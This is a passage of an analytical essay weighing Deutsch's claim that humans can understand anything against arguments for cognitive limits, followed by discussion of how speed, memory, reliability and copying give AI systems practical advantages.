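In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, the science journalist John Horgan argues that Rees's view is the more scientific of the two, because biology describes humans as animals that natural selection shaped to reproduce, not to understand black holes. He considers denying Rees's view the real regression.

### Universality is too common

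Strictly speaking, no brain is a universal computer, because a universal computer has unlimited memory and every brain's memory is finite. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2<sup>n</sup> different states. Suppose it must read a row of opening brackets and then check whether the right number of closing brackets follows. If the row can be longer than 2<sup>n</sup>, two different lengths must leave the machine in the same state. It will then give the same answer for both lengths when the same closing brackets follow, so it will get one of them wrong.

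*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) argues that Deutsch makes a category mistake, because all universal computers are equal in theory but real ones differ enormously in what they can do. The premise is true, and Deutsch admits most of it. He tells Patel that by "any" program he doesn't literally mean any, since people die and finding the shortest route through enough cities could take longer than the age of the universe. A superintelligence would have a finite memory too, so the objection does not put it in a different category from people.

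Universality is also a problem for Deutsch's argument because even very simple systems can have it. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on, is universal if the grid is large enough. Critics in internet forum debates about Deutsch often point out that an ant's brain is probably universal in the same idealised sense, yet ants don't understand arithmetic. His defenders reply that the ant has the hardware but lacks the software, since one can teach a person to carry out any program but can't teach an ant to do so.

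Deutsch would agree, at least about apes. He told Patel that intricate changes at the level of neurons could probably give an ape a fully human intellect, even though it has much less memory. But then everything he says about hardware is also true of an ordinary ape. Its brain is universal, and somebody could extend its speed and memory and add any special parts it lacks. It still doesn't understand quantum theory, so the facts about hardware can't explain why humans could understand everything. The argument therefore depends entirely on the claim about software, which Deutsch holds tentatively.

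### Running a program without understanding it

A person who can run any program can run a superintelligence's program, but that may not enable her to think whatever it thinks. The clerk worked through a theorem-proving program by hand without learning what the proof was about. Someone could likewise run a program that gives explanations without understanding them.

In a thought experiment, a woman who reads English but not Hungarian sits in a room with endless paper and a rule book that contains the superintelligence's whole program. The rules are in English and describe Hungarian letters only by their shapes. A typical rule tells her to find a certain squiggle, check whether the tally on a certain page has reached seven, and if so copy a different squiggle onto a fresh sheet. Someone passes in a question in Hungarian about the origin of space and time. She follows the rules without error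 for, say, a billion years, then passes out several pages of Hungarian. Physicists outside read them and find a correct and clear explanation.

She has carried out every step the machine would have, but she doesn't know that the question was about physics. She can't put the answer another way or apply it to a new case, and if a misprint in the rule book had turned the answer into nonsense, she would have handed it over without noticing.

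The philosopher John Searle invented a room like this in 1980, with Chinese instead of Hungarian, to argue that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. The usual reply is that the whole system of person, rules and paper does understand. That may well be right, but the woman is then only one component of something that understands, much as a processor chip is, and the claim was that *people* can understand everything. Even if she memorised the rule book, she would still only be matching shapes.

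Deutsch does not make this mistake himself, because he distinguishes the universal computer from the universal explainer. The room is a problem for supporters of his who conclude directly from Turing universality that humans can understand anything.

Rees draws the same distinction in *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits* (Confluence), where he accepts Deutsch's point that any process is computable in principle. His example is the Mandelbrot set. To test whether a number c belongs to the set, one starts from zero and repeatedly squares the current number and adds c. If the results stay within bounds forever, c belongs. For c = −1 they alternate between −1 and 0, so −1 belongs, but for c = 1 they go 1, 2, 5, 26 and keep growing, so 1 does not. The complex numbers fill a plane, and those that belong to the set form an endlessly intricate shape. A modest computer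 can draw this shape, but nobody could visualise it from the rule alone the way they can visualise a square.

The example is weaker than it looks, because picturing something is only one way of understanding it. Mathematicians have proved a lot about the Mandelbrot set, including that it is all in one piece. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) distinguish representational access (having an accurate theory of something) from imaginative understanding (finding that theory intuitive). Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube. Geometers can work out how many corners, edges and faces it has, though probably none of them can picture one.

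### Patel's objection from differences between people

If every healthy person is a universal explainer, everyone can in principle understand what the cleverest people understand. Patel doubts this. He cites an American literacy survey that put more than a fifth of adults in its lowest band, some of whom could not find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asks whether they could have invented quantum computing.

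Deutsch says that people who read poorly could understand quantum computing in the right circumstances. Brain damage can make a task impossible, but he argues that a deficiency as common as poor reading must be a software problem. His colleague Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want it enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's own relatives, who had to migrate to a very alien place, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Someone raised to think in terms of pride and fear would have to learn much more than a language to understand quantum computing, and Deutsch thinks poor readers are in a similar position.

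Patel finds it odd that, if people can freely choose their software, the same people would choose both low test scores and badly paid jobs. He adds that the IQs of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on different days. Deutsch replies that correlations are everywhere. He says IQ might depend on how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and adults might be responding unconsciously to some feature of appearance that twins share.

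This is a bad explanation by Deutsch's own standard. It relies on an unknown trait that affects parents without their knowledge, and he can adjust that trait to fit any twin study, just as a storyteller can adjust the Persephone myth to fit any winter. But twin studies don't refute him. He allows that people can differ in speed and memory, and inherited differences in IQ might consist only of these. He also says that software can be genetic, meaning present from the start, and still be changeable.

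A real counterexample would be a healthy adult who badly wanted to understand a theory, had unlimited time and patient experts to help, and still failed. Nobody has run this experiment. Forum defenders of universality ask readers to imagine trying to understand one theorem by the mathematician Terence Tao under these conditions, and most readers feel they would succeed. Sceptics ask at what IQ this becomes possible, and why at exactly that point. That is a reasonable question about an ability that supposedly has no degrees, but the threshold could be well below the ordinary human range. Everybody above it would then differ only in how long they took.

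Patel also gives the example of a cat that climbs onto a worktop and jumps at a door handle, and seems to have formed a theory about the door and tested it. He suggests that if a cat can have bounded creativity, human creativity may also have bounds. Deutsch attributes the cat's behavior to a very sophisticated inherited program, which would lead the next cat to do the same thing in the same circumstances. He counts storytelling, which no cat does, as creative.

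There is no agreed test for which creatures are universal explainers. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch denies that one can test for general intelligence the way one tests software. But he accepted a challenge from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and agreed that he would be convinced if a future model solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it reached the solution.

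### Is a human with vast add-ons still the human of the claim?

If a physicist connected a processor to her brain and then understood a theory that nobody had been able to follow, Deutsch would count this as a human understanding the theory. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* calls that a shift of definition, because such radical augmentation would create a different kind of intelligence.

People have long extended their minds, though. The philosopher Daniel Dennett writes in *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991) that the brains we are born with are no doubt incapable of grasping even long division without pencil and paper or something similar. Boudry and colleagues add statistics, computer models and other people to these aids. No climate scientist could model the climate unaided, and probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the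 scientific community does. It is hard to say at what point between using a pencil and having an implant a person would stop being human in the sense the original claim intends.

But the two ends of the series differ, because a schoolchild who puts down the pencil still knows what division is, while the physicist who switches off her processor may remember only that the theory once made sense. She might be no better at explaining it to her old self than at explaining semiconductors to a kindergarten class. And if any computer counts as an extension of the human mind, Deutsch is right by definition, because humans would understand whatever a superintelligence understands as soon as they owned one.

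Add-ons show only that people have what Bostrom calls indirect reach, meaning they could build, or become, something that understands. Deutsch's example of love has the same limitation, because the patient can't love until he has had an operation, and most people alive today haven't had one.

### McGinn and Chomsky on closed minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the opposing view its standard definition in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot be extended to grasp it. McGinn asks readers to imagine a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. This mind could never form the concept of an atom, so it could notice that heated gas expands and wonder why, but it could never understand the true explanation, even though that explanation involves nothing magical.

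McGinn believes that humans are in this position with consciousness. He thinks some natural property of the brain must account for it, but humans can't conceive of that property. Introspection shows people their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain. Looking at a brain shows only things laid out in space, and no arrangement in space seems like the kind of thing that could explain an experience. Scientists can't infer the property either, he argues, because they reach new concepts by extending the ones they have, as they got to molecules by imagining very small objects. To explain what they observe in a brain, they need only more physical concepts.

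A more intelligent mind would not necessarily be better at solving the mind-body problem. McGinn says in a footnote that even descendants with much larger frontal lobes could not solve it if they still got their concepts from perception and introspection. He leaves open whether any possible mind could. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, discussing McGinn in *Too hard for our kind of mind* (London Review of Books), says that perhaps we are "smart in the wrong way". This fits badly with the idea that intelligence is a single scale running from chimpanzees through humans to superintelligence. If McGinn is right, a machine could be far more intelligent than us and still fail to solve the problem, while a less intelligent mind with other sources of concepts might find it easy.

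Noam Chomsky, the linguist, reaches a similar conclusion from biology. He divides the questions that puzzle people into problems, which human minds can solve, and mysteries, which they can't. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he calls the existence of mysteries a truism for anyone who regards humans as part of the organic world. The genes that let an embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he sees no reason why minds should be different. Rats can learn complicated mazes, but no amount of training will teach them one that requires turning right at every prime number. In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, he asks whether humans are "some kind of angels" who are exempt from such limits.

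Pinker dismisses superintelligence, but he agrees with Chomsky that human understanding has limits. Boudry and colleagues quote Pinker asking in 1997 why anyone should have expected a mind designed by natural selection to grasp all truths. So one can accept these limits without believing that anything will ever be built to exceed them.

Boudry and colleagues answer the biological argument by comparing an adding machine with a computer. Both have a definite structure, but the adding machine can only do sums, while the computer can run any program. A fixed structure therefore doesn't have to mean a fixed range of abilities. Other animals may be like the adding machine and humans like the computer. Whether human *understanding* is open-ended in this way is the same question about software that came up earlier.

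Chomsky has the best short reply to Deutsch. Deutsch describes progress as unbounded, and Chomsky is willing to suppose that the search for better explanations could go on forever. But an infinite set can still leave things out. There are infinitely many English sentences, for example, and none of them is in Greek. In the same way, people could keep finding deeper explanations forever and still miss some that another mind would find obvious.

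### Whether anyone understands quantum mechanics

Both sides appeal to physics. Horgan says physicists accepted quantum mechanics because it works and not because it makes sense, and that it has made reality less comprehensible. To Deutsch it makes perfect sense, on the many-worlds interpretation, in which a particle takes every path open to it, each in a different universe. Horgan objects that very few other physicists find this compelling, and asks whether an explanation that convinces almost nobody is really an explanation. (It can be, since heliocentrism once convinced almost nobody. But it makes a poor exhibit for the power of human minds to understand anything.)

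Chomsky thinks that science gave up on full understanding long before this. Newton called it a great absurdity that one body should act on another across empty space. His successors got used to the idea, and in Chomsky's view they stopped trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories. Boudry and colleagues see this kind of history as progress. The ideas that the Earth moves and that microbes can kill also once went against common sense, and today children take them for granted.

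The experience of physics students suggests a middle position. Beginners in quantum mechanics have to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results. Experts often know roughly what the answer should be before they calculate, and sense that a conclusion is wrong before they can say why. They develop this intuition partly by analogy. The uncertainty principle, for example, is much less strange to somebody who already knows that a short pulse of any wave has no precise wavelength. Experts therefore have far more understanding than the woman in the room, though less than anyone has of a thrown ball. Boudry and colleagues expect the limits of understanding to feel like this in general, more like sinking into a swamp than hitting a wall. They accept that there may eventually be some theories nobody can understand.

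### The difficulty of identifying a closed concept

A clear example of a concept that humans cannot grasp would help, but it is hard to produce one, because it apparently requires knowing what the concept is, what human minds are like, and why the two don't fit. Boudry and colleagues point out that McGinn therefore has to know more about consciousness than his own theory allows. They want those who claim that a mystery is beyond human understanding to show that no possible combination of tools, collaborators and future inventions would bring a solution any closer.

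They also imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens could have reported that humans evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and so could not understand curved space-time unless their biology changed. Human biology has hardly changed since, yet people understand curved space-time well enough to correct satellite navigation for it. This is the strongest evidence for Deutsch's view, because it shows how easily a plausible argument for closure can fail.

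Dennett objects to the comparison with animals. A monkey doesn't understand electrons, but they don't puzzle it either, because it can't understand the question. Humans do understand questions about consciousness. Dennett asks McGinn for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely can't understand the answer. McGinn had offered the examples of a person born blind, who can't conceive of seeing red, and humans, who can't conceive of a bat's echolocation, but Dennett says McGinn merely assumes that they can't. Dennett also asks why a brain that can parse every sentence of a language couldn't understand the sentences that state the solution. But the example of the woman in the room is relevant here too, because someone can follow the grammar of a sentence without having its concepts.

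McGinn can meet part of this challenge. People can refer to a thing without understanding it, as someone without the concept of an atom can still talk about "whatever makes gas expand". So people could ask a question whose answer they are unable to understand. But humans cannot prove that an answer will always be beyond them. They can see that rats lack the concept of a prime number because they have that concept themselves, and no one is in that position with regard to humans.

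Dennett's point about the monkey does not answer Rees's worry, in *What are the limits of human understanding?*, about phenomena that we are not even aware of. If such phenomena exist, we would be like the monkey and feel no puzzlement about them. We should therefore expect a lack of examples whether Deutsch or Rees is right, so the lack is not evidence for either view.

### What the argument settles

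If thinking is a form of computation, Deutsch's argument shows that the woman in the room would eventually write down every answer that any superintelligence could compute. But her answer took a billion years, so the argument doesn't show that humans could reach all of those answers in practice.

Deutsch hasn't proved that the software in human heads can understand every explanation, and his opponents haven't proved that any explanation is beyond it. The history of physics is a good reason to expect that people could learn many ideas they would never have found for themselves. But it includes only ideas that people did manage to learn, so it can't show whether there are ideas that people can't learn.

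## When more speed, memory and copies become a new ability

Even if people can in principle understand everything, a superintelligence might do things no human can do in practice, simply because it has more speed, memory and copies of itself. Depending on the task, these advantages can turn a job that always failed into one that usually succeeds, or they can make almost no difference.

### Small gains over many steps

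Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a single mistake ruins the result. A worker who gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 0.5% chance (0.9<sup>50</sup>) of completing the task. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 60% chance. Somebody who saw only the finished tasks would think the second worker had an ability the first lacked, although they differ only in how often they make mistakes.

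*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and no mistake can be repaired, the longest task a system completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

| Success per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps | Steps at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 7 |
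| 95% | 60% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 693 |

Raising a system's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 points to its score on a test of single steps, but it lets the system complete tasks ten times as long.

Speed can also make a worker more reliable by leaving time to retry. Suppose a worker gets each step right 90% of the time, notices every mistake, and has time for a second attempt. A step then fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time if the attempts are independent. The chance of completing a 50-step task rises from 0.5% to 60% without any new skill. Retrying doesn't help if mistakes go unnoticed or the second attempt repeats the first one's error. It also doesn't help if one of the steps is beyond the worker's ability, because the chance of completing the task is then zero.

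Sinha and colleagues tested language models on a deliberately easy task. The prompt listed many five-letter words, each with a number. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take about 69 turns to make a mistake in half of its runs, so Qwen3-32B's accuracy must have dropped along the way.

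The cause was partly the growing length of the transcript and partly the mistakes in it. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the transcript, the models made more mistakes later. Larger models kept going for longer but still had this weakness, while models that reason before they answer did not. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without it, while its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

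Extra computation spent on thinking in sequence produced a new ability here. Pooling the answers of many parallel runs didn't match the gains from using a larger model.

### How long a task AI systems can finish

The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the longest measured horizon on software tasks in January 2026 was about five hours, and that her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. A model released two and a half months after the five-hour model reached about 12 hours.

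If the chance of failure is the same for each hour of work, a rise from five hours to 12 means that the hourly chance of failure fell from about 13% to 6%. That let the model attempt jobs that would take a person more than a full working day, though a lower error rate is not a new kind of thought. The 12-hour estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks.

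The time-horizon scale can also make progress look more sudden than it is. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

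The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the constant failure rate in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He points out that it would explain why a system that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and the same for Tuesday's, it has a 25% chance of getting through both. The horizon for 99% success would be about one seventieth of the horizon for 50%, so very reliable work would have to be much shorter.

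Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate falls during a task, and falls faster for humans than for AI. If so, a human would do better on very long tasks than an AI with the same 50% horizon.

But a failure rate that appears to fall can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 90% chance in each hour of a hard one, and that both kinds are equally common. On one-hour tasks it succeeds 50% of the time on average. On two-hour tasks it succeeds 81% of the time on the easy kind and 1% on the hard kind, an average of 41%, where a single constant failure rate would give 25%. The failure rate seems to fall over time, though it is constant within each task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI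 agents*, proves that curves like METR's are compatible even with a failure rate that rises during each task. Such curves therefore can't show that humans recover from mistakes better than AI does.

In METR's data on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This suggests that more attempts would help with the mixed third but do little for the tasks it always failed.

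METR extended its tests in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgement. The models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The arithmetic of reliability applies to such a task only once a system can do every step at least some of the time, and one of those steps is having a good idea.

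### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers argued about sudden abilities a few years earlier. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities, including multi-step reasoning, were absent from small language models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. They called an ability emergent if models did no better than chance up to a certain scale and far better than chance beyond that scale.

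Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be an illusion created by the choice of score. For example, a test might require a ten-digit answer and give credit only if every digit is right. As a model's accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. On a graph of the scores, the ability seems to appear suddenly, even though the accuracy per digit rose steadily.

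Later work has mostly accepted this criticism but hasn't treated it as settling the question. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that abrupt jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, disappeared when scoring allowed partial credit. It then raises the question of whether an ability that improves smoothly on one measure and abruptly on another should still count as emergent. Genewein and colleagues (2026) conclude only that at least some of the apparent jumps may come from the metric.

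The criticism weakens the case for a mysterious change inside the model, but the practical change is still real. Someone who needs a correct ten-digit answer can't use one with seven correct digits, so the all-or-nothing score measures what matters to that person. A smooth curve also doesn't mean that anyone predicted the ability. Researchers can look for a smoother measure once they know which ability to examine, but according to the survey, emergent abilities are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models.

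### Pinker's objection about search

So far the worker has known which steps to take, but in a discovery, most of the work is finding them. If a new theory depends on 20 choices in a row, with 10 options each time, there are 10<sup>20</sup> combinations. A machine that tests a million of them per second would need about three million years to try them all, and one a thousand times faster would still need about three thousand.

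Now suppose the original, slow machine has better judgement, and can rule out seven of the 10 options at every step without discarding the right one. Only 3<sup>20</sup> combinations remain, about 3.5 billion, and the machine checks them all in an hour.

Pinker's objection to the thousandfold Einstein rests on this arithmetic. A thousandfold speed-up lets a search cover only about ten more yes-or-no choices in the same time, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Pinker therefore called it "a rounding error" in the time needed to find a correct theory, and argued that discovery depends on searching the tiny region where true theories are likely to be. John Lawrence Aspden, commenting on Aaronson's blog, replied that the search would still run a thousand times faster. He is also right, but a search that would have taken three million years would still take three thousand, which is too long to be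 useful.

Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein already has Einstein's judgement, so he begins with three options per step rather than 10. Speed also helps him more, because a thousandfold speed-up lets a searcher go six steps further with three options per step, but only three steps further with 10. Pinker's objection therefore fails for the discoveries that Einstein made. If his eight years of work on general relativity were taken up by thinking, the same speed-up would shrink them to about three days.

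It is less clear what the fast Einstein would do next. In a thousand years of thinking, he could solve a thousand problems that each take a year. But if every additional choice doubles the work, he could explore any one of those problems only about ten choices deeper. Extra speed would then lead to many more discoveries of the same difficulty but few that are much harder.

Ernest Davis, who took part in the original email debate, imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 a thousand times. This scientist rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution, and Davis expected him to produce thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthrough. Davis agreed that a sped-up Einstein would soon have made the real Einstein's great discoveries, but doubted that anyone could say how much more he would have discovered.

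Aaronson conceded that Einstein might not have achieved much more with a thousand years at his peak and all of modern knowledge, though he considered this a radical view and not a sensible default. Einstein did spend decades on an unsuccessful alternative to quantum mechanics, which gives Davis some support. But that is one person working on one very hard problem, and a thousand years would leave plenty of time for other problems.

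Genewein and colleagues agree with Pinker about what makes search succeed. They say that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually all realistic domains, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from better prior assumptions, rules of thumb and short cuts. But computing power can also produce judgement. DeepMind's AlphaZero played huge numbers of games against itself and used the results to get better at choosing which moves to examine. It became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go without a change to its basic design. Pinker's contrast between quality and raw speed therefore applies most clearly to a system that never learns from its searches.

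### Whether quality is only extreme speed

Katja Grace, who ran the reading group behind *Superintelligence 5*, asked whether Bostrom's quality superintelligence is a separate form of superintelligence. If people could in principle compute whatever a quality superintelligence computes, it would seem to be only radically faster than they are.

One participant answered that making a system 10% faster shortens every task by the same proportion, while a better method can leave most tasks as they were and make one of them thousands of times faster. For example, sorting a list by comparing every item with every other takes about n<sup>2</sup> operations for n items, while better methods take about n log<sub>2</sub> n. For ten items, that is 100 operations against 33. For a million items, it is a trillion against 20 million, so the better method is 50,000 times faster, and the difference keeps growing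 as the list gets longer.

The same is true of the search for a theory. Cutting the options at each choice from 10 to three is equivalent to a speed-up of about 29 billion times when there are 20 choices, and the square of that number when there are 40. We can therefore describe higher quality as greater speed for any one problem, as Grace suggested, but no fixed speed-up makes the worse searcher equal to the better one on every problem.

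Speed can also turn into quality. Another participant in the reading group pointed out that running more trials of an experiment reduces its error rate, and that repetition can match an apparent gain from better trial design. Bostrom's forms of superintelligence overlap because he defines quality superintelligence by what it can do that humans in practice cannot, and enough speed could sometimes meet that definition.

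Someone who has a universal computer may still not know what to run on it. A third participant imagined giving a monkey an extremely fast computer. The monkey might want unlimited bananas but would have no idea how to use the computer to get them. A person would do better but would still depend on human judgement to choose the programs.

### Paper as extra working memory

Working memory holds the ideas a person is thinking about at the moment. Bostrom puts its capacity at four or five chunks and expects machines to have far more. Grace wondered how much this matters, since people can write things down on paper. She allowed that paper wouldn't be enough if people actively work with several ideas at once in their heads.

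An engineer's design must satisfy 30 requirements, some of which may conflict, and she can list them all on paper. If conflicts occur only between two requirements, she has 435 pairs to check, which takes a little over an hour at ten seconds per pair. If a conflict appears only when six particular requirements apply at once, she has 593,775 combinations to check, which takes 69 days without sleep at the same rate. If she can think about only four requirements at a time, she may also fail to recognise a six-way conflict when she reaches it, even with all six written in front of her.

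A computer can check for conflicts in an instant if the person using it can state exactly what counts as a conflict. This is possible in much of engineering and mathematics. But when the hard part is noticing that several facts belong together, the person doesn't know what to tell the computer to look for.

People also get around the limit by packing more into each chunk. An expert can treat a whole theorem or a familiar circuit as one item, and a member of the reading group observed that each chunk comes with many associations. New concepts can therefore partly substitute for a bigger working memory. But somebody has to find the concept first, perhaps by holding all its parts in mind at once.

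Working on paper is also slow. An ordinary laptop's memory, say 16 gigabytes, holds about 16 billion characters. The laptop can read them in seconds, but a person writing one character per second would need about five hundred years to copy them out.

A larger working memory may require much more computation, even for a machine. If a mind compares every pair of ideas it holds, five ideas need 10 comparisons and nine need 36. If it tries every possible order, five ideas need 120 trials and nine need 362,880. One participant suspected that this rapid growth is why human working memory is so small.

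Current AI systems can have material in view without using it well. In four experiments on two reasoning models, Zhao compared a task with a version that asked for twice as many steps. The first steps were the same in both versions, but the models were less accurate on them in the longer one every time. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the model had to consult, even though for one model these added only 144 tokens, or pieces of text, to the prompt.

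Limited input and output may even be an advantage. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep and abstract models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine with very fast input and output might not need such abstractions, and so might never learn to form them. Training on human writing seems to give models many human abstractions, but it is an open question whether it gives them enough.

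### Six advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more or better computers:

- Input and output speed. Language models can already take in several books in seconds.
- Internal processing speed. A system can think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once.
- Working memory and memorisation. Existing systems have memorised large parts of the internet.
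- Substrate independence. A system can move to a faster or more efficient computer, possibly while it is running.
- Lossless replication. Engineers can copy a system together with everything it has learned, and can pause it, back it up and restart it.
- Shared learning. Copies can exchange complete records of their experience, and identical copies can even share the raw adjustments that training makes to them.

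The first three are larger amounts of things that people have. The last three are things that people can't do at all. A surgeon with 30 years of experience can teach students, but she can't turn them into surgeons with 30 years of experience overnight. A company could train one AI system on many lifetimes of simulated operations and then run ten thousand copies of it. Each copy might think much as a person does, and the group would still have an ability that no group of people has. (Genewein and colleagues note one complication, which is that watching somebody else's decisions doesn't always teach a system what would happen if it acted itself.)

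Copies help most when a single attempt has a small chance of success and a correct answer is easy to recognise. If each of 500 copies has an independent 1% chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. Adding copies doesn't help if each has no chance. Copies also suit jobs that divide into separate parts. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand workers could do them in an hour. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

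Human science is a partial precedent. One member of Grace's reading group used four lists of important advances to estimate that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He blamed poor organisation, while others thought earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Copies that share everything they learn would reduce the organisation problem but use up the easy discoveries even faster.

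Genewein and colleagues say that running more copies doesn't make any individual model more intelligent. But they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. They are less certain that computing power, money and natural resources can keep growing for long enough. Their conclusion is plausible partly because they measure a superintelligence against a large group of experts, and adding more and faster workers is a direct way to meet that standard.

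### Hutter on speed and intelligence

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, though people often treat them as one event. A speed explosion is a rapid increase in computing resources, and it can happen without an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond the human level.

Hutter imagines a society of minds in a simulated world. If engineers speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. If the engineers instead use the extra computing power to add inhabitants, no individual's intelligence grows without limit. The intelligence of the whole society might, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more individuals take part.

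If a mind speeds up but its surroundings don't, it can think longer about each observation and should therefore make better decisions. But it also gets less new information per hour of thought. A sped-up Einstein, for example, would still have to wait for experiments. There may be a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed amount of evidence.

More speed doesn't help with a task that people can already do perfectly. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a computer a billion times faster can't play any better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by brute force would take far too much computing, so more thinking still improves play. Hutter considers the possibility that life as a whole is closer to noughts and crosses than people assume, with humans already near the best possible performance. Faster minds would then differ from humans only in their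 speed and information, and people could record their actions and follow them in slow motion.

He can't rule this out but doubts it. His main reason is that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, without simply being faster, and he knows of no good argument that the series stops near us.

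## What the difference between apes and humans shows

Most people who argue about superintelligence, including Hutter, compare species at some point. Vinge used a dog and Rees a chimpanzee, while their opponents conclude from the same animals that humans have already crossed the last important threshold. Apes are the best test of the comparison because they are our closest living relatives and psychologists have given apes and people the same tasks.

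### Darwin's claim and the reply to it

Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between humans and other animals is "one of degree and not of kind". He also called the difference "enormous" and said it would remain "immense" even if an ape had improved as much as the dog has over the wolf (quoted in Penn, 2011, *why are we so odd?*).

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that Darwin was wrong to think human and animal minds differ only in degree, because only humans can reason about relations between relations. Many animals can learn that two objects look alike, but a preschool child also understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, though the pairs look nothing alike. Penn and colleagues think no other animal can do this, or explain events by causes it can't see, such as beliefs and physical forces.

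Some animals do pass tests that seem to require such reasoning. In one test, the experimenter shows a sample pair, and the animal must choose another pair whose members are related in the same way. After AA it should choose BB over CD, and after EF it should choose GH over JJ. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass by judging how varied each display looks, without a concept of sameness.

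They cite an experiment by Fagot and colleagues, in which two baboons and two people learned this task with 16 icons in each display, either all alike or all different. The experimenters then cut the sample to two icons. This hardly affected the people, but the baboons did no better than chance whenever the two icons were different. One measure of variety is entropy, which is 0 bits for identical icons, 1 bit for two different icons and 4 bits for 16 different icons. If the baboons were comparing amounts of variety, they now had to tell 1 bit from 0 instead of 4 bits from 0, which is harder.

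Baboons are monkeys, but Penn and colleagues also mention three orangutans and a gorilla that passed a two-item version without any training in symbols. Penn and colleagues can explain this too, since an ape might be judging how much a single feature, such as colour, varies. But any set of pictures has some visible amount of variety, so it is hard to see how an ape could prove them wrong on a test of this kind. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, adds that nobody yet knows which early experiences lead to relational thought in children, and that the same experiences might lead to more relational thought in animals.

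Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, says the gap between ape and human minds looks like a break only because all our closest relatives are extinct. If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals were still alive, we might see a series of intermediate minds. He agrees that psychologists should look for uniquely human traits, but thinks it is premature to conclude that a single trait explains all the differences.

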